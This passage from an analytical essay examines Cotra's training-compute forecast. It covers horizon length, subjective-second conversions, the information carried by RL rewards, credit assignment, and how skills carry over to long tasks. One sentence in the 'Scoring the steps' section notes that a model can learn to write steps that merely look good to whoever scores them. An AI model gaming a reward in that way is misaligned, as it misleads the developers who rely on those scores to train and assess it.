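Cotra's short range ends at 1,000 subjective seconds, so a 10,000-token episode falls in her medium range at rates below 10 tokens per subjective second and in her short range at rates above that. Her median training requirements for the two ranges differ by a factor of 3,000. A forecaster who chose between the ranges by converting episode length to subjective seconds could change the forecast by that factor by switching from 8.4 tokens per second to 28, even if the model's training stayed the same.

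### When the rate cancels

Let c be the FLOP a model uses per token, r the number of tokens per subjective second, and n the number of tokens per reward. Then:

- F = c × r
- H = n / r
- F × H = c × n

The conversion rate r cancels out, as it did for the computation a task takes. For a GPT-5-class model, c is 1e11 to 6e11, so writing a 10,000-token episode takes 1e15 to 6e15 FLOP whether the episode counts as an hour or a second. Learning from the episode takes further computation, which doesn't depend on r either.

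The rate doesn't cancel if F and H come from different comparisons. A forecaster might take Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for F and use the speed of conversation for H. Multiplying 1e16 by 3,125 seconds gives 3e19 FLOP per episode, which is 5,000 to 31,000 times too high for a GPT-5-class model. The result would be right for a model that used 1e16 FLOP on every 3.2 tokens, but that model would have about 1.6e15 parameters, several times more than the one Cotra imagined and thousands of times more than GPT-5 uses per token.

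Even a forecaster who matches F and H correctly can make the estimate depend on r again through the parameter count. Cotra's formula uses the parameter count to set the number of data points, and she inferred that count from F at about 33 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. The table applies her ratio to a model that uses 3e11 FLOP per token and trains entirely on 10,000-token episodes. No developer trains this way, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

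| Tokens per subjective second | F | H | F × H | Parameters inferred from F | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 9.6e11 | 52 minutes | 3e15 | 2.9e10 | 1.2e27 |
| 100 | 3e13 | 100 seconds | 3e15 | 9.1e11 | 1.9e28 |
| 3,333 | 1e15 | 3 seconds | 3e15 | 3e13 | 3.1e29 |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of 260, although all three rows describe the same model. Assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives the model about 1.5e11 active parameters, and using that parameter count gives 4.5e27 FLOP in every row.

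A forecaster makes the opposite error by keeping F at 1e16, because it comes from the brain, and using r to work out both the horizon and the size of an ordinary language model. A higher r then shortens the horizon and shrinks the model, so the training estimate falls in proportion to r to the power 1.8. Raising r from 3.2 to 100 cuts the estimate by a factor of about 490, whereas the same change raised it 16-fold in the table. For an existing model, the safest approach is to count its parameters and the tokens in its episodes, without using subjective seconds.

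### How much one reward conveys

With r set aside, how much a model must process to get feedback depends on n, which reasoning models have greatly increased. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token could reveal up to 16 bits, but text becomes more predictable as the model learns, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a reward for passing or failing conveys at most one bit. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens per attempt at agent tasks like METR's,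 which would make the difference about three million times.

A pass-or-fail reward can convey at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits if the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and to 0.08 bits if it succeeds on 1%, because nearly every result is then an expected failure.

Multiplying a horizon-based estimate by these ratios would count the episode's length twice. Of the 30,000-fold gap, a factor of 10,000 comes from that length, which H already includes. Only the remaining factor of three, the ratio of 3 bits to 1, is new, and it rises to about 37 if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Sparse rewards therefore make H somewhat longer than the episode, but far less than 30,000 times longer.

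Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models absorb very little information from outcome rewards. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards held at most 320,000 bits. Training about 3 million added parameters and leaving the original 8 billion unchanged worked as well as training all 8 billion. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, using 5.3 million episodes. By the same estimate, those rewards held at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

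But a small amount of information can be enough. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord that its author calls speculative, notes that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect in a few hundred or thousand training steps, and that strong gains can appear within ten. It suggests this is because the reward concerns only the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the useful signal is sparse but cleanly separated from the noise. Ord had also acknowledged that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

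The best evidence for the reply is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than rewarding outcomes, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token. If bits per token were what mattered, fine-tuning should work far better.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also shows how poorly Cotra's formula fits this kind of training. The underlying model has 37 billion active parameters, according to Marjanovic et al., and the formula gives about 4.8e11 data points for a model of that size. The reinforcement learning used about 90,000 times fewer episodes, which was possible because the model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that outcome rewards work only on a strong model that already succeeds some of the time, and that they could not teach language from scratch.

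Breadth also matters a lot for a transformative model, and Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, a few million episodes might be enough for competition mathematics, but a developer would need many more to cover every kind of work.

### Why Cotra thought horizons might be shorter

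In 2020, Cotra gave six reasons to think that developers could rely less on long feedback loops than her evolutionary argument suggested. The one most relevant to chains of thought is that people make long-term decisions through short steps of reasoning. Someone who sells a company, for example, can usually explain that the offer was good because the company wasn't worth that much, and that it would have needed many more users to be worth the price. A developer might train a model to do single steps like these, have it link many of them together, and then train it to give the conclusion directly. The model could learn to make a decision that depends on thousands of steps without any feedback that took thousands of steps to arrive.

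This is the idea behind *Expert Iteration*, a method in which a slow search finds good answers and a network learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in essentially this way.

Cotra's other reasons were:

- **Early approval can stand in for late results.** Adults praise a child for doing homework long before it pays off. Human ratings or examples could do the same for a model, and a small network that learned to predict the ratings could then score a large one many times.
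- **Short skills may stretch.** A large enough model that practises arithmetic on longer and longer numbers would probably end up able to handle numbers far longer than any in its training.
- **Long-term behaviour may be simple.** If so, a model could learn it from few examples, even though each example is expensive.
- **Some valuable work comes in short episodes.** A venture capitalist, for instance, looks at a new company, decides whether to invest and moves on to the next.
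- **The model may only need to act at the start.** The consequences can then play out in a simulation, which Cotra expected to cost much less than running the model.

She thought it would take years to build the infrastructure for all this. She found it more plausible that H could be reduced to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

DeepSeek's training combined long feedback with something close to Expert Iteration. Marjanovic et al. describe the stages. DeepSeek first rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format. It then trained a second model to imitate R1-Zero's filtered and corrected chains, along with others, and trained that model further with rewards. The second model supplied about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then returned to the pretrained model and trained it to imitate those examples and 200,000 others, before a final round of reinforcement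 learning.

During imitation, the model gets a score on every token of the chain. DeepSeek therefore used rewards for whole episodes to find good chains of thought, and feedback on single tokens to teach models to reproduce them. Cotra had imagined the model learning to jump to the conclusion, whereas DeepSeek-R1 learned to write out all the steps. Imitation reduces the need for whole-episode feedback in training, but not the compute needed to run the finished model. It probably can't replace the episodes entirely, because it works much less well when a model learns only from its own successes.

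Software suits short episodes well, because a program can test a bug fix as soon as the model finishes it. The point about letting consequences play out also applies to agents, which spend part of each episode waiting for other programs to run. Waiting adds nothing to H, since the model processes no data in the meantime, but running those programs can require a lot of computing. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent that learned to work through a computer's command line, reports that running the tasks for one batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computer time.

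### Scoring the steps

A developer could shorten the wait for feedback by scoring parts of the chain. If the model got a score after each of ten 1,000-token steps, n would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed that this kind of feedback, called a *process reward*, can improve mathematical reasoning. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards are harder to collect than rewards for the final answer, and easier for a model to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. A model can learn to write steps that merely look good to whoever scores them, which is easier than faking a solution to the problem.

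The standard methods give every token in an episode the same credit. Zhang notes that if an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and the attempt fails, dozens of correct actions afterwards get the same penalty. Zhang found 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that divide the credit more finely.

Most methods for crediting individual steps don't shorten the wait for feedback, because they work out each step's credit from the final results. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a growing family of methods that compare steps across several attempts at the same task. These can help a model learn more from each episode, perhaps reducing the number of episodes it needs, but the attempts still have to finish first. The paper's own method instead has a separate model judge each step and adds that judgement to the usual signal,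 so in principle a score could arrive as soon as the step ends. However, the judge has to be reliable, and the paper cites a benchmark on which specially trained judges did worse than ordinary language models on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Agents that researchers described in 2026 still depend mainly on the outcome:

- *WebCoder* (2026), on building websites, uses attempts of up to 116,736 tokens. Its step signals move credit around within an attempt without changing the total.
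- *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a model for scientific work, gives one final reward per session. It reduces the credit for particular messages with clear errors, such as a malformed tool call, when the session succeeds anyway.
- *AgentOmnia* (2026) has models grade some attempts against a list of criteria, but then turns the grade into a simple 0 or 1.
- *T1* replaces pass or fail with the number of checks the agent's work passes. With ten checks there are eleven possible scores, which could convey up to 3.5 bits instead of one. The score still arrives at the last token, and a second network estimates how much each earlier part contributed.

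Judging by the published evidence, developers have improved what a model learns from an episode much more than they have reduced the time it takes to get a real result. The leading companies may be doing more in private.

### Whether short practice carries over

H would hardly depend on the length of the tasks if skills from short episodes carried over fully to long ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether skills carry over in this way, using school mathematics problems joined into chains, where each answer feeds into the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter.

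The 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If mistakes on each problem were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Keeping track of earlier results seems to be a separate skill. Training on single problems raised the score on two-problem chains only to 39% and didn't improve scores on longer ones. Training only on five-problem chains didn't help either, because the model almost never solved one and so had almost no successes to learn from.

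Lengthening the chains gradually worked much better. After practising on chains of one to five problems in turn, the model solved 59% of the two-problem chains and 9.8% of the five-problem chains, up from 3.6%. Training on chains of up to four problems had already raised the five-problem score to 9.2%, so most of that gain came before the model had practised on any five-problem chains. Skills therefore carried over to longer tasks, but the study shows this most clearly for tasks one step longer than the model had practised, and the final scores were still low.

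In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) extended useful reasoning much further than earlier researchers, who had reached about three or four times the training length. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only if it finishes within a fixed number of tokens, so it learns to stop by then, and its text tends to become repetitive if it continues. In the new method, the model writes for a limited stretch, summarises its progress in a paragraph or two, discards the rest and continues from the summary, so each stretch looks like the ones it practised, however long it works.

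A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens scored 40% on a student mathematics competition when limited to 16,000 tokens, and nearly 70% when allowed 512,000. At 3.2 tokens per subjective second, it trained on 83-minute episodes, and its score kept improving as it was given more time, up to 44 hours. At brain-based rates both times would be seconds or minutes, but the longer would still be 32 times the shorter.

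This is the strongest evidence here for Cotra's idea of composing short pieces of reasoning. But it is limited because a model can restart a mathematics problem any number of times, so some of the extra tokens probably went to new attempts rather than to one long line of thought. A model that manages a project for a month has to deal with the consequences of its early mistakes.

### Averaging tokens and episodes

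To show how H averages over short and long feedback, Cotra imagined an agent that has to control a complicated body. Learning to move at all is hard, but feedback is immediate. Learning which way to go is easy, but the reward comes only after 10,000 steps to the left. If the agent needs N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is:

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Cotra's long example happens to be as long as the 10,000-token episode. Suppose 1% of a model's training samples are such episodes and the rest are single tokens. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101 tokens per sample. That is about 32 subjective seconds at 3.2 tokens per second and about one second at 100 tokens per second. Both are well inside her short range.

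Those episodes are 1% of the total by number but contain 99% of the tokens. If 1% of the *tokens* were in episodes instead, the average would be 1.01. The table compares the two ways of counting. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it uses a length of 10,000 tokens for all 5.3 million episodes, which is probably too high because the model's answers started shorter and grew during training.

| Training mixture | Share of tokens in episodes | Share of samples that are episodes | Average tokens per sample |
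|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.36% | 1 in 2.8 million | 1.004 |
| 1% of tokens | 1% | 1 in a million | 1.01 |
| Half of tokens | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1% of samples | 99% | 1 in 100 | 101 |

The same ambiguity affects the AI Futures Project's guess about the mix of tasks in training. The earlier estimate of 91 seconds for H is correct if the group's percentages are shares of samples. If they are shares of subjective time, H is 1.1 seconds.

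The average is also almost useless for estimating how long the longest episodes are. If half of all tokens are in episodes, the average is about 2 whether each episode has 10,000 tokens or a million. The average does measure total training compute, since an average of 2 means that training processes twice as many tokens as it would if every sample were a single token.

A forecaster needs to know how many long episodes a transformative model would require, and the average horizon length, H, doesn't show this. Suppose the model needed a billion episodes of a million tokens each, on top of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. H would be about 69 tokens, or 21 subjective seconds at 3.2 tokens per second, which still counts as a short horizon. A forecaster who looked only at H might conclude that long feedback hardly mattered. Yet over 98% of the tokens would be in episodes that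 each last 3.6 subjective days, and the training would process 69 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's pretraining did.

The mixture formula also counts every token equally, although generating an episode uses the hardware less efficiently than processing existing text in pretraining. Developers also collect several attempts at each problem to compare them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per problem, so each problem could take 160,000 tokens.

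### Training costs and running costs

In Cotra's formula, a longer horizon increases the compute needed for training but doesn't change F, the compute needed to run the model for a subjective second. That makes sense for many kinds of feedback. If a company rates a customer-service model once per call instead of once per sentence, the model may need more training, but handling a call afterwards takes the same compute as before.

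With chains of thought, episodes often get longer because the model has learned to write more about each problem. At 3e11 FLOP per token, going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the compute needed to write one training episode from 3e15 to 3e16 FLOP. If the finished model writes as much for its users as it did in training, each answer also takes ten times as much compute, but F still doesn't change.

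In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer chains of thought. From benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that a gain requiring 100 times more computation at inference would typically require 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. He concludes that further progress of this kind will mostly require models to write many more tokens, which will raise running costs by orders of magnitude.

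Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The finished model also doesn't have to write as much as it did in training. Marjanovic et al. found that limiting DeepSeek-R1's tokens could cut its costs substantially with little loss of performance. The 13-fold annual fall in prices described earlier also supports Epoch AI's argument, because it measures the cost of reaching a fixed score and so already includes any change in the length of the chains. Ord's argument is stronger for new abilities, since a model may need very long chains at first, until someone finds a shorter way.
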